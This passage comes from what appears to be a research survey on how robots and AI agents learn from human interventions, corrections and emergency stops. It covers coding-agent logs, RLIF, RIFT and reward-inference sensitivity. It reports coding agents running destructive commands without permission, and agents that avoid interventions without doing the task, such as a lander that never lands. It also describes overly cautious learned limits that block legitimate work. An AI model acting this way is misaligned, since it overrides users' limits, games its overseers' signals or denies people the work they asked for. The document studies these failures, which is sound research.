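| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and time to reason | 64.1% | 21 | 74 |

Before training, Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step. Training mainly made it predict fewer, and it then missed 29 of the 37 interventions. Half of its remaining intervention predictions were correct, which is much better than chance when people intervene at one step in seven. Further training on data from people with one intervention style usually improved its predictions for that style. The exception was the takeover group, whose data contained only 11 steps with interventions.

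The researchers also built the trained models into a web agent that asks for input only when it expects an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 percent higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Four of the sixteen had used both agents. The study didn't include an agent that simply asked less often, which people might have rated just as highly.

### Pushing back against coding agents

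Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had installed a tool that logs their work with coding agents. In each turn, the user writes a prompt and the agent works until it finishes or the user stops it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. In another 45.7 percent, their next message resisted or corrected what the agent had done.

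| Reaction | What the user does | Example | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing facts, or changes the direction or requirements | "you changed the wrong file" | Part of the 45.7% |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead | "undo that" | Part of the 45.7% |
| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "the tests are failing" | Part of the 45.7% |
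| Hard interruption | Stops the agent while it is still working | Halting an installation when the request was to edit a text file | 4.5% |

The published rate of 45.7 percent combines corrections, rejections and failure reports. A language model sorted the messages. In 67 of 100 test cases, it chose the label that two people had agreed on, and in 79 it correctly identified whether the message was pushback. The rate could therefore be off by several points, and a breakdown by category would be even less reliable.

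The categories also don't separate the agent's mistakes from the user's changes of mind. "Actually the API uses POST not GET" and "on second thought, skip the tests" both count as corrections, although the agent was wrong only in the first.

The timing of hard interruptions is clearer. Some agents first write a plan and then leave planning mode to carry it out. Leaving planning mode makes up 0.1 percent of the agents' steps, but it was the last step before 14.7 percent of interruptions. Many users apparently stop the agent after seeing its plan but before it changes any code. A learner that marks the steps before an interruption as failures will penalize the agent for reading files and writing a plan, even though those steps let the user object in time.

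Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives reasons why people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7 percent, people stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone, which is closer to approving of its work than to criticizing it. In another 7 percent, they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the program.

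Preventing harm is not among the listed reasons, but some of the corrections may have prevented it, and the list leaves out about a third of the interruptions. Anthropic used Claude to group the reasons, so the shares also depend on how Claude interpreted each session.

### When the user has a new goal

Users were changing the requirements in 5 percent of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled. Baumann and colleagues found that the user mainly kept changing the goal in 4.6 percent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0 percent of the others.

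Users also change their goals and correct the agent as a result, which is another cause outside the four defined at the start. The agent may have done exactly what the user asked, in which case the correction gives no evidence about whether its earlier steps were good. Spencer and colleagues' method labels the last steps before a takeover as bad, so it would teach the agent that following the original request was a mistake. A learner should judge those steps by the request in force at the time.

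Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested whether agents can follow such changes. They used a language model to split each of 165 web tasks into an opening request and a later message. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a mistaken request (a revision) or withdraws a requirement (a retraction). It arrived once the agent had taken 60 percent as many steps as it took when given only the opening request.

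Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was the strongest of the six models tested. When the message was an addition, the model completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 without the message. When the message was a revision, it completed 89, compared with 4 without it. The agent often used the new information but still failed on almost half of the tasks.

When a user changes the goal partway through a task, the agent has to undo the steps that depended on the old goal. In one failure, a user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to a university, and the agent began to fill in a route planner. The user then added that the trip should start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so its final comparison was for the wrong route.

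The researchers invented these interruptions, so the benchmark doesn't show how often people change their minds or how they phrase it. It also makes each change of mind explicit, while real logs can leave it unclear whether one happened. A CowCorpus participant who objects to the toothpaste may have wanted a particular brand from the start, or she may have formed a preference when she saw the agent's choice. The agent could reasonably remember the brand in either case. But if she objects because she has decided to buy soap instead, the agent hasn't learned which toothpaste she prefers.

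### More experience, fewer approvals, more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around 10 sessions.

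Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Their higher rate of interruptions therefore doesn't show that they are less satisfied with the agent. In the tunnel study, by contrast, novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, but those novices had no actions to approve.

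An algorithm that counts only interruptions would miss the objections of new users who refuse an action when the agent asks for approval. It could also learn from approvals, but people often give them without much thought. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, a company that makes a coding editor. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests.

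Expertise in the subject of a task also affects how many actions a correction could refer to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A novice's prompt typically set off about 5 actions, and an expert's about 12. An expert who objects at the end of a turn could therefore be objecting to any of more than twice as many actions as a novice.

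We can't tell from these ratings whether experts correct the agent more often, because the classifier that assigned them relied partly on corrections. But the study suggests that novices give up more often. In sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of novices quit with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent of everyone else. Baumann and colleagues note that their own data may leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned. A model trained on such data would learn less from the people the agent served worst.

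### Which corrections should outlast the task

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why developers objected to what agents did in 20,574 coding sessions, some of them from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of such pushback. The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38 percent of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27 percent, and gone beyond the task in 10 percent. An episode could belong to more than one category.

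"Constraint" has a broader meaning here than in the earlier definition. Some developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation or to reuse an existing to-do list. Another wanted a small database change but got a full migration. In more severe cases, the agent ran destructive commands without permission, including changes to cloud infrastructure that put user data at risk. If a learner treated every violated instruction as a permanent limit, it would block a lot of useful work.

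None of these studies tested whether users wanted a correction to apply again. The table below is a judgement based on examples from them.

| Correction | Probable cause | Should it apply to later tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| The shoes must cost less than $100 | A requirement of this purchase | No |
| This is the wrong brand of toothpaste | Preference | Yes, when buying toothpaste, but a low price might outweigh it |
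| The route should start from Randyland | New or missing detail of the goal | No |
| The person operates a dropdown menu herself | Help for a stuck agent | Only as an example of how to use the menu |
| Make only a small change to the database | A requirement of this change | Not without further evidence |
| Mark tasks as done only after I approve | Preference about how to work together | Probably, within the same project |
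| Don't change the cloud infrastructure without permission | Safety limit | Yes |

The first row shows that a strict requirement can still be temporary. The buyer may refuse every pair of shoes over $100 today and spend $200 next month. Even the cloud limit depends on permission. A developer who stops an agent from deleting a database today may ask it to delete the same database next week, but she never wants the agent to delete it without being asked. An agent that learned never to delete databases would refuse her legitimate request, and one that learned only to protect this database might delete another.

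The same command can be harmless in one project and unacceptable in another, so a list of commands that users have interrupted would describe their limits poorly. Gomes and McPeak built a small AI model that takes this context into account when it reviews a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. It checks whether the user's request justifies the action, and it can open files to determine what a command would do.

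Ordinary logs may also contain few examples of such limits. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of sessions from Cursor's own developers, but the worst cases were too rare in normal use, so they had to invent examples in which an agent reads secrets or touches a running product's data. Anthropic's study of autonomy estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer.

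Tang and colleagues found that 90.5 percent of their episodes took developers' effort and reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage. The share of corrections that concerned safety could still exceed 9.5 percent. The language model that rated severity agreed with experts in only 64 percent of test cases, and it rated the damage that occurred rather than the damage developers feared. If a developer stops the agent just before it deletes a database, for example, the only damage in the log is a little lost time.

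## Why avoiding interventions is not the same as doing the task

Even if every correction marked a real limit, a robot that had learned all the limits would still need a goal to pursue within them. Some researchers nevertheless train robots only to avoid interventions. This approach assumes that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will also perform its task, as *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) states explicitly.

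Their robot drove along sidewalks while a person followed with a remote control and took over when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway. A neural network trained on 17.4 kilometres of driving, with 1,926 such disengagements, learned to predict which steering commands would lead to another. The robot then chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. The planning formula also had a term for heading towards a goal, but the researchers set its weight to zero because their routes had no junctions.

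The assumption was reasonable for this robot because it could only choose which way to turn. A robot that keeps moving and has to stay on the sidewalk will mostly end up following it. If the robot could also choose its speed, it could avoid every takeover by standing still.

### A penalty for each intervention

*RLIF*, by Luo, Dong and colleagues, applies the same idea to robots in general. The robot gets a reward of −1 for the last step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise the total. Like Spencer and colleagues' method, this is meant to teach the robot to avoid trouble, not only to recover from it.

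In simulation, the supervisor was a program with one policy for acting and a separate value function for judging the robot. If the value function rated the supervisor's action above the robot's by more than a margin δ, the supervisor stepped in about 95 percent of the time. Otherwise, it stepped in about 5 percent of the time. The table gives success rates for the pen task and, for the other tasks, scores as a percentage of a reference expert's.

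| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, interventions based on value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Rotating a pen | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

A supervisor that could barely walk trained a robot to walk well, but only because it was much better at judging walking than at doing it. The supervisor used a value function to decide when to intervene, and the robot learned how to walk from the timing of those interventions. When the same supervisor was given a value function learned from an even poorer expert's data, the robot's score fell from 103 to 34.

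A person also supervised a real arm and stepped in whenever its behaviour looked suboptimal. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20 trials. The person would also have corrected an arm that merely hovered beside the hole, so the arm could avoid interventions only by doing the task.

RLIF did much worse in *Q-OIL*, where it was one of two algorithms that learned almost nothing from real supervisors. The supervisors tended to step in when progress had stalled rather than right after a bad action, so the penalty could easily fall on the wrong step. However, the other algorithm that failed did have a task reward. Training also lasted only 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, so RLIF may have needed longer.

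Late reactions cause a similar problem. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained simulated cars and found that a fixed penalty for each intervention worked less well than one that depended on the car's action. By the time a person reacts, the car may already be steering out of trouble, and a fixed penalty would punish it for that. Their penalty is 0 if the car's action and the person's point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Removing the penalty didn't work either. The car could then learn to provoke takeovers, for example by driving off the road, because the person would then drive well.

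Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ supervisor's shortfall + δ × ε / (1 − γ).

The supervisor's shortfall is the smaller of two values, the shortfall of the policy she acts by and that of the policy she judges by. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from these two policies, and γ is the discount applied to each later step. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100. If ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the last term is 5. If δ is 2, the last term is 100, as large as the highest possible total, so the guarantee is worthless. The proof also assumes that the supervisor applies the same margin in every state, so it doesn't cover someone who watches closely near the stairs and relaxes elsewhere.

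### Three squares in a corridor

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, by Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, explains when avoiding interventions is enough. It describes each policy by its visitation frequencies, which measure how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t).

The sum runs over all steps t, starting at 0. The factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies add up to 1.

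A delivery robot starts in the middle of a corridor of three squares, with stairs on the left and a door on the right. It can go left, wait or go right, and once it reaches either end, it stays there. With γ at 0.9, the first step counts for 10 percent of the total and all later steps together for 90 percent. The last two columns of the table show how often two different supervisors would object.

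| Policy | Time in the middle | Time at the stairs | Time at the door | Strict supervisor objects | Lenient supervisor objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Always wait | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Go right | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

The robot can also choose at random. If it waits or goes right with equal probability, it spends 18 percent of its time in the middle and 82 percent at the door. These frequencies lie between those in the last two rows of the table. The achievable frequencies form a triangle whose corners are the three policies in the table. Larger problems give a shape with more corners and dimensions, called a polytope. This holds if the robot can carry out any random mixture of actions, which a particular neural network may not allow.

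Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. The intervention rate is the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all states and actions. Because this is a weighted sum, it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the triangle. It is therefore lowest at a corner or along a whole edge, unless it is the same everywhere. In a polytope, the corresponding set is called a face, and every policy on it has the lowest possible intervention rate.

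The strict supervisor stops everything except the best action, which is going right. Only one corner of the triangle has an intervention rate of zero, so a robot that avoids interventions must go to the door. The lenient supervisor stops only the move towards the stairs, so the intervention rate is zero along the whole edge between waiting and going right. That edge includes a robot that never leaves the middle square.

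Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative interventions are by the largest difference in task reward between two policies on the face. A small difference means the interventions nearly determine how well the robot does its task. If the robot earns 1 for each step at the door, the difference is 0 with the strict supervisor and 0.9 with the lenient one. The lenient supervisor may be completely right about the stairs, but her interventions contain no information about the delivery.

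RLIF's best results come from supervisors much like the strict one. In one test, the robot had to follow a precise route across a grid of 36 squares. The supervisor judged every step by its value, and the robot found the route from interventions alone.

### The lander that stayed off the ground

Pronovost and colleagues tested a lenient supervisor in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a marked area. The simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop only if the craft was descending too fast near the ground. A craft trained with RLIF learned to avoid the stop by staying away from the ground, so it obeyed the safety rule but never landed. Repeated training runs also produced quite different ways of flying, as one would expect if many policies avoid interventions equally well.

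Under certain assumptions, including that at least one policy is never stopped, RLIF provably has no task reward within the permitted region. This region excludes every action that might trigger a stop or lead to a state where a stop can no longer be ruled out. The excluded set resembles a backward reachable tube, with the supervisor's stop in place of the crash. Nobody intervenes inside the permitted region, so every step there earns 0 and all policies that stay within it have the same total reward.

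The learning algorithm still has to choose among the policies that avoid interventions equally well. RLIF uses a kind of reinforcement learning that adds a small bonus for acting unpredictably. As the weight on this bonus approaches zero, avoiding interventions takes priority, but the bonus still breaks ties between those policies.

In the corridor with the lenient supervisor, the robot has two permitted actions in the middle square and only one at the door. It can earn the bonus only in the middle, so the best policy under this rule waits there with a probability of about five in six at each step. If the robot had many permitted actions at the door, the same rule could favour going there. The choice depends on where the robot has more options, which has nothing to do with the delivery.

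### Keeping close to an earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses an earlier policy to break the ties. This policy might come from copying demonstrations, and it should already have some idea of the task. RIFT minimizes

interventions + ω × departure from the earlier policy,

where ω sets how much the departure matters. At each state, the departure is the average of log(new probability / earlier probability) over the actions the new policy takes.

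Suppose the earlier policy in the corridor goes right 60 percent of the time, waits 20 percent and goes left 20 percent. With the lenient supervisor and a very small ω, RIFT produces a robot that never goes left, waits 21 percent of the time and goes right 79 percent. If the earlier policy waited 80 percent of the time and went each way 10 percent, the new policy would still wait about 84 percent of the time, which is no better than RLIF. In both cases the robot learns from interventions to avoid the stairs, but it reaches the door quickly only if it starts from the first policy.

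RIFT's intervention rate is provably no higher than the earlier policy's, and is lower unless the earlier policy's rate was already as low as possible. This guarantee covers interventions, not success at the task. RIFT also needs an earlier policy that gives every action at least some probability, since it can't add actions the earlier policy rules out.

In tests on the lander, a simulated cheetah and a two-legged walker, the supervisor stopped the robot when its action was worse than the best one by more than a set threshold. For the lander, thresholds of 5, 3 and 1 counted as weak, medium and strong interventions. RLIF did well when interventions were highly informative and worse as they became weaker, while RIFT improved on the earlier policy across most of that range. RIFT's advantage was largest when interventions were weak and the earlier policy was good.

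Pronovost and colleagues also made the lander's supervisor slow or unreliable.

| Supervisor | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts at once | 62% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 90% of good runs needlessly | 67% | 91% |
| Stops about 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

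Needless stops do more harm than missed ones because they end the run, so the craft gets little experience of the last part of the landing. When nearly every run had a needless stop, RIFT was no longer clearly better than RLIF.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLIF. In these tests, RLIF was RIFT with ω set to zero, and the supervisor could only stop the craft. In the original RLIF experiments, supervisors also took control and training started with some demonstrations, and both gave the robot examples of the task. The table also omits the earlier policy's success rate, so it doesn't show how much the late interventions contributed to RIFT's 99 percent.

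The way the software records an emergency stop also affects the results. If it records the stop as the natural end of a run, the robot loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. The researchers tested this with the penalty for interventions removed, so training should have left the earlier policy unchanged. The craft still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore records a stop as an interruption and estimates what would have followed.

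### When neither source describes the task

RIFT can fail when the interventions and the earlier policy lack the same information. In one version of the lander test, the supervisor's rule concerned only horizontal flight. RIFT usually landed, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which the rule did nothing to prevent. Another test used an earlier policy trained only on the interventions. That policy succeeded in almost half of its runs, and RIFT barely changed that rate because the policy contained nothing that the interventions didn't already provide.

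RIFT worked better with a supervisor who was too strict. When the supervisor's rule covered descents that a skilled pilot would normally make, the craft learned to descend more slowly than either the expert or the earlier policy. If it missed the landing area, it sometimes circled back to try again.

No rule for choosing among policies that avoid interventions can be right for every task. If two such policies differ, they take some action in some state with different frequencies, so some task that rewards or penalizes only that action will favour the policy the rule didn't choose. In the corridor, a robot making a delivery should go to the door, but a robot waiting for a visitor in the middle square should stay there. The lenient supervisor wouldn't intervene in either case.

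Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT with programs instead of human supervisors. The programs mostly decided when to intervene by comparing the robot's current action with the best one, and the takeovers in *Q-OIL* suggest that people don't intervene that way. The delay tests are encouraging, but they used a fixed delay, which is simpler than the behavior of a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

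Where engineers can write down a task reward, they can use it instead of an earlier policy to describe the task. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with a robot hand that grasped objects and opened drawers. An operator pressed a pedal to take over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace, had dropped an object or was losing its grip. A neural network learned to predict takeovers one step ahead, and the robot's policy received a small penalty for actions likely to lead to one.

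Yin and colleagues kept this penalty out of the reward and the value function. They argue that adding it there would change which policy is best, might make the robot avoid harmless movements, and would spread the operator's habits to the values of earlier states. The robot completed a three-part drawer task in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 of 20 for a version without the prediction network. That network also helped the robot learn values, so we can't credit the whole gain to the penalty. The researchers didn't test a version with the penalty in the reward, and the single operator knew which method was running.

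The takeover penalty can still change the robot's behaviour, because the policy takes it into account when choosing actions. But the penalty is at most 0.16, for a takeover that is certain to happen at the next step, while success earns a reward of 10. The robot would therefore accept that takeover to raise its chance of success by about 2 percentage points, even if the operator had pressed the pedal to enforce a limit she never wanted crossed.

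## What each misreading does to the learned objective

Yin and colleagues set their takeover penalty by hand, but a robot that learns its objective from corrections can also end up with too small a penalty, without anyone choosing it. The damage depends on what caused the corrections and what the designers thought caused them. A few invented numbers for the delivery robot illustrate this.

### Four errors in one corridor

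Suppose the operator never wants the robot to pass within half a metre of a resident, but the engineers assume she is expressing a preference. The robot therefore picks the passing gap x, in metres, that minimises

k·x + w·max(0, 0.5 − x).

The first term is a penalty of k per metre of gap, for the extra time a wider gap takes. The second is a penalty of w for each metre the gap falls short of 0.5 metres. The robot has learned from her corrections that w is 2.

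| Price of time, k | Cost of a 0.5 m gap | Cost of no gap | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Keeps 0.5 m |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Drops to 0 m |

If the company starts paying for punctuality and k rises from 1 to 3, the robot will brush against residents, whereas a true limit would hold for every k. More corrections won't help while k stays at 1, because any w above 1 makes the robot keep its distance, and the log therefore fits a w of 2 as well as a w of 200. Corrections made after k rises would reveal the error, but by then the robot is already heading for someone. If it responds by raising w to 4, it will brush against residents again when k reaches 5.

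If the operator likes the robot to leave 1.5 metres out of courtesy and the engineers make that gap absolute, the robot has no permitted path where only 1.2 metres is available, so it stops. Further corrections of the same kind only strengthen the 1.5-metre estimate. Eventually someone has to drive the robot through by hand. Her passing at 1.2 metres would expose the error if the algorithm took it into account, but an algorithm that never restores a possibility it has ruled out, like that of Xie and colleagues, couldn't use this evidence.

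The other two errors concern when the robot should stop for someone walking towards it. The robot travels at 0.4 metres per second, so if a resident approaches at 0.6, the distance between them shrinks by 1 metre per second. The operator wants the robot to stop when they are 1.0 metre apart, but she takes half a second to react, so the log records 0.5 metres. If the engineers treat the recorded distance as the one she wants, the robot will stop too late. Later corrections at the same closing speed would seem to confirm the mistake, because she would press the button just as the robot stopped by itself. A correction made when the resident is standing still would reveal it, because the distance then shrinks by only 0.4 metres per second and the log would record 0.8 metres.

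If a novice always steps in one second early, the log records the same 1.0 metre limit as 2.0 metres. More data from her won't change that, though data from people with different training might. Once the robot stops at 2.0 metres, nobody has a reason to correct it, and a method that treats the absence of corrections as approval will count this as success. If the log combines her stops with the late operator's, the average is 1.25 metres, which looks plausible but is close to the true limit only because the two errors happen to be in opposite directions.

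| Misreading | Too bold or too cautious? | Does more data remove it? | Would later corrections expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit read as preference | Too bold | Only data from times when crossing the limit pays more | Yes, but perhaps after a collision |
| Preference read as limit | Too cautious | No, if the operator is consistent | Only where space is short and someone drives the robot through |
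| Delay read as intent | Too bold | Only if closing speeds vary | Not at the same closing speed |
| Habit read as limit | Too cautious | Only data from people without the habit | Hardly ever, since nobody needs to step in |

Excessive caution can last a long time because the robot no longer enters the situations that would show the caution is unnecessary. The engineers would have to look for it in slow deliveries, much as they would with a robot that avoids interventions by neglecting its task.

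### How large a penalty must be

A large enough penalty can act like a limit, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* calculates how large. It considers people who have different goals but share a penalty K for every unsafe step. If a run has L steps and the rest of a person's reward is never more than M in size at any step, everyone ranks every safe run above every unsafe one as long as

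K > 2 × L × M.

With 100 steps and an M of 1, the worst safe run earns −100 and the best unsafe run earns 100 before the penalty K is subtracted, so K must exceed 200 for every safe run to rank above every unsafe one. A reward learned from unlimited comparisons between runs will then rank safe runs first too.

However, this guarantee covers only the order of the runs. If engineers add the learned reward to the reward for a new task and give it too little weight, the task can outweigh safety, as k outweighed w in the corridor. Giving it too much weight makes the robot also adopt the personal goals of the people who supplied the data. In one test, most users shared a goal and contributed ten times as much data as the others. The learned reward still favoured safe runs, but it overrated runs that suited the majority's goal. The researchers' solution is to learn whole behaviours that people accept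 and train the robot to combine them, so that engineers don't have to add the two rewards.

### Corrections that no available objective explains

In the corridor, the robot's objective included the gap. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when the objective leaves out what the person cares about. In one example, a robot arm can learn only how much a cup's height above the table matters, but the person is trying to keep the cup upright. Her pushes also change the height slightly, so an ordinary learning algorithm keeps revising the weight it gives to height, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

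Their remedy is a measure called situational confidence, β. For each push u, the robot works out u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. It then calculates

β = n / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)],

where n is the number of dimensions in which a person can push and λ is the weight on effort. Suppose n is 2 and λ is 1. A push of 3 units down and 4 units sideways has a strength of 5, but 3 units would have been enough to change the height. The confidence is 1 / (25 − 9), or about 0.06. If 4.9 of the 5 units had pointed down, it would have been about 1. A low value suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot has no feature for.

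To interpret these values, the researchers told 12 people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The robot can then estimate the probability that a new push concerns a feature it knows and scale its learning by that probability. If the probability were 10 percent, a push that lowered the weight on height by 0.3 in the method of Bajcsy and colleagues would lower it by only 0.03.

Another 12 people corrected a real arm with and without this measure. When the objective lacked the feature they were correcting, the arm with the measure followed a path significantly closer to the correct one, which the researchers had shown participants beforehand. When the objective included the feature, the two versions did about equally well. People also reported less unintended learning with the measure, but they didn't think the arm completed the task significantly better or understood them significantly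 better. This makes sense, because the measure can keep the arm from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it a feature that its objective lacks.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask, or in some assistive tasks ignore the correction. Ignoring it would be dangerous if the correction marked a safety limit. For example, someone might push a robot's arm away because the cup of hot coffee it is carrying is too close to her body. If the robot had no feature for people and ignored the push, it would return to its old path. When a correction might mark a safety limit, stopping to ask seems the better default.

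A robot can also be confident in a wrong inference. In one test, people demonstrated paths that kept the cup away from their own bodies, but the robot had features only for efficiency, the table and a laptop. Some of the paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

Confidence would probably also be high for all four errors in the corridor, because a wrong penalty or distance explains the corrections well. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence doesn't show whether the objective lacks a feature or the robot has a wrong model of how people act.

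### How much a small error in the human model matters

A system that ignores delay or habit has the wrong model of the person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one pessimistic and one optimistic result about such errors. The pessimistic result is that in tasks with continuous actions, for any data and any assumed model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very different from the inferred one. The proof constructs this person by making her depart from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

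The optimistic result is a bound:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person.

The model's error is zero if it predicts the person's choices perfectly, and c measures how sharply those choices distinguish between rewards. If c is 0.5 and the model's error is 0.1, the squared error in the learned reward is at most 0.4, so the error itself is at most about 0.63. Reducing the model's error to a quarter would halve that limit to about 0.32.

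The bound requires c to be above zero. Hong and colleagues explain this condition by saying, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it to vanilla switch. They also assume that only one reward fits the data best. Safety limits come close to violating both assumptions. When k is 1 in the corridor, a w of 20 and a w of 200 predict nearly the same behaviour, so c is close to zero and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

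Hong and colleagues also simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and found that errors in the learned reward grew gradually with errors in the assumed model of the person. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to land because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The robot's estimate of the landing pad's location improved steadily as its assumed model of the players moved from near-perfect piloting towards this imitation. This was a favourable test, since the reward had only one unknown number and the researchers improved the assumed model by mixing in the correct model.

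Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They point out that two rewards can be very close by Hong and colleagues' measure and still rank all policies in opposite order. They also note that several rewards usually fit the data equally well. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only if two rewards rank all policies identically.

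They prove that, by this measure, even a tiny error in the discount on later rewards or in the model of how actions change the world removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one. The second kind of error matters to supervisors because an operator may misjudge a robot's brakes, on which the safety limit depends. A wrong assumption about how randomly people choose does not have this effect in their analysis, which supposes that the learner knows exactly how often the person takes each action.

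These are worst cases over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that engineers may avoid them by allowing only certain rewards, as long as the true one is among them. The formula with k and w restricts the rewards in this way, but it excludes the operator's true objective because no finite w is equivalent to a limit.

Engineers can't always solve the problem by learning the reward and the model of the person together. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner can't recover both from a single set of data just by preferring the simplest combined explanation. Engineers need other information about an operator to separate her limit from her habit.

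### Measured damage

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared how people's irrationality affects reward inference with what happens when a robot ignores it. In simulations where the robot knew what kind of irrationality it was dealing with, irrational behaviour sometimes made rewards harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality affected inference far more than these differences did. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away, and the robot concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. An operator who looks only a few seconds ahead could mislead a robot in the same way.

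*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from a wrong model of emergency stops. Its simulated supervisor becomes more likely to stop the robot as its recent mistakes add up. In one test, the learning algorithm assumed the supervisor was 20 times as sensitive to mistakes as she really was, so when she let the robot continue, it treated this as much stronger approval than it was. Other robots learned from demonstrations, comparisons and ratings as well as stops. The table shows average scores over ten runs in two simple grid worlds, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is nearly optimal.

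| Feedback | Wrong assumption | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops only | None | 84.1 | 90.0 |
| Stops only | How readily the supervisor stops the robot | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| All four kinds | None | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All four kinds | How readily the supervisor stops the robot | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| All four kinds | How reliable the demonstrations are | 38.1 | 50.0 |

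Other feedback made up for nearly all the damage from misread stops, although the robots that used all four kinds also had more feedback in total. The other feedback couldn't make up for treating an erratic demonstrator as nearly perfect. This is a concern for learning from takeovers, because what a person does after taking control is a short demonstration, and many of the corrections in *Q-OIL* were poor. The result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding about random choices, since these robots had only one demonstration, which was too little to estimate how often the person would take each action.

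In simulated driving, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examined situations in which a program had found a way to avoid trouble. Delaying the expert's takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the rate of collisions with the road user involved from 11.1 to 28.0 percent, while taking over earlier than usual brought no clear benefit. A car that learned the delay as if the expert had intended it could therefore become much more dangerous, and one that learned to react too early might lose time for little gain in safety. These figures come from late takeovers, not from cars trained on them, so the humanoid experiment by Zhu and colleagues is better evidence of the effect on training.

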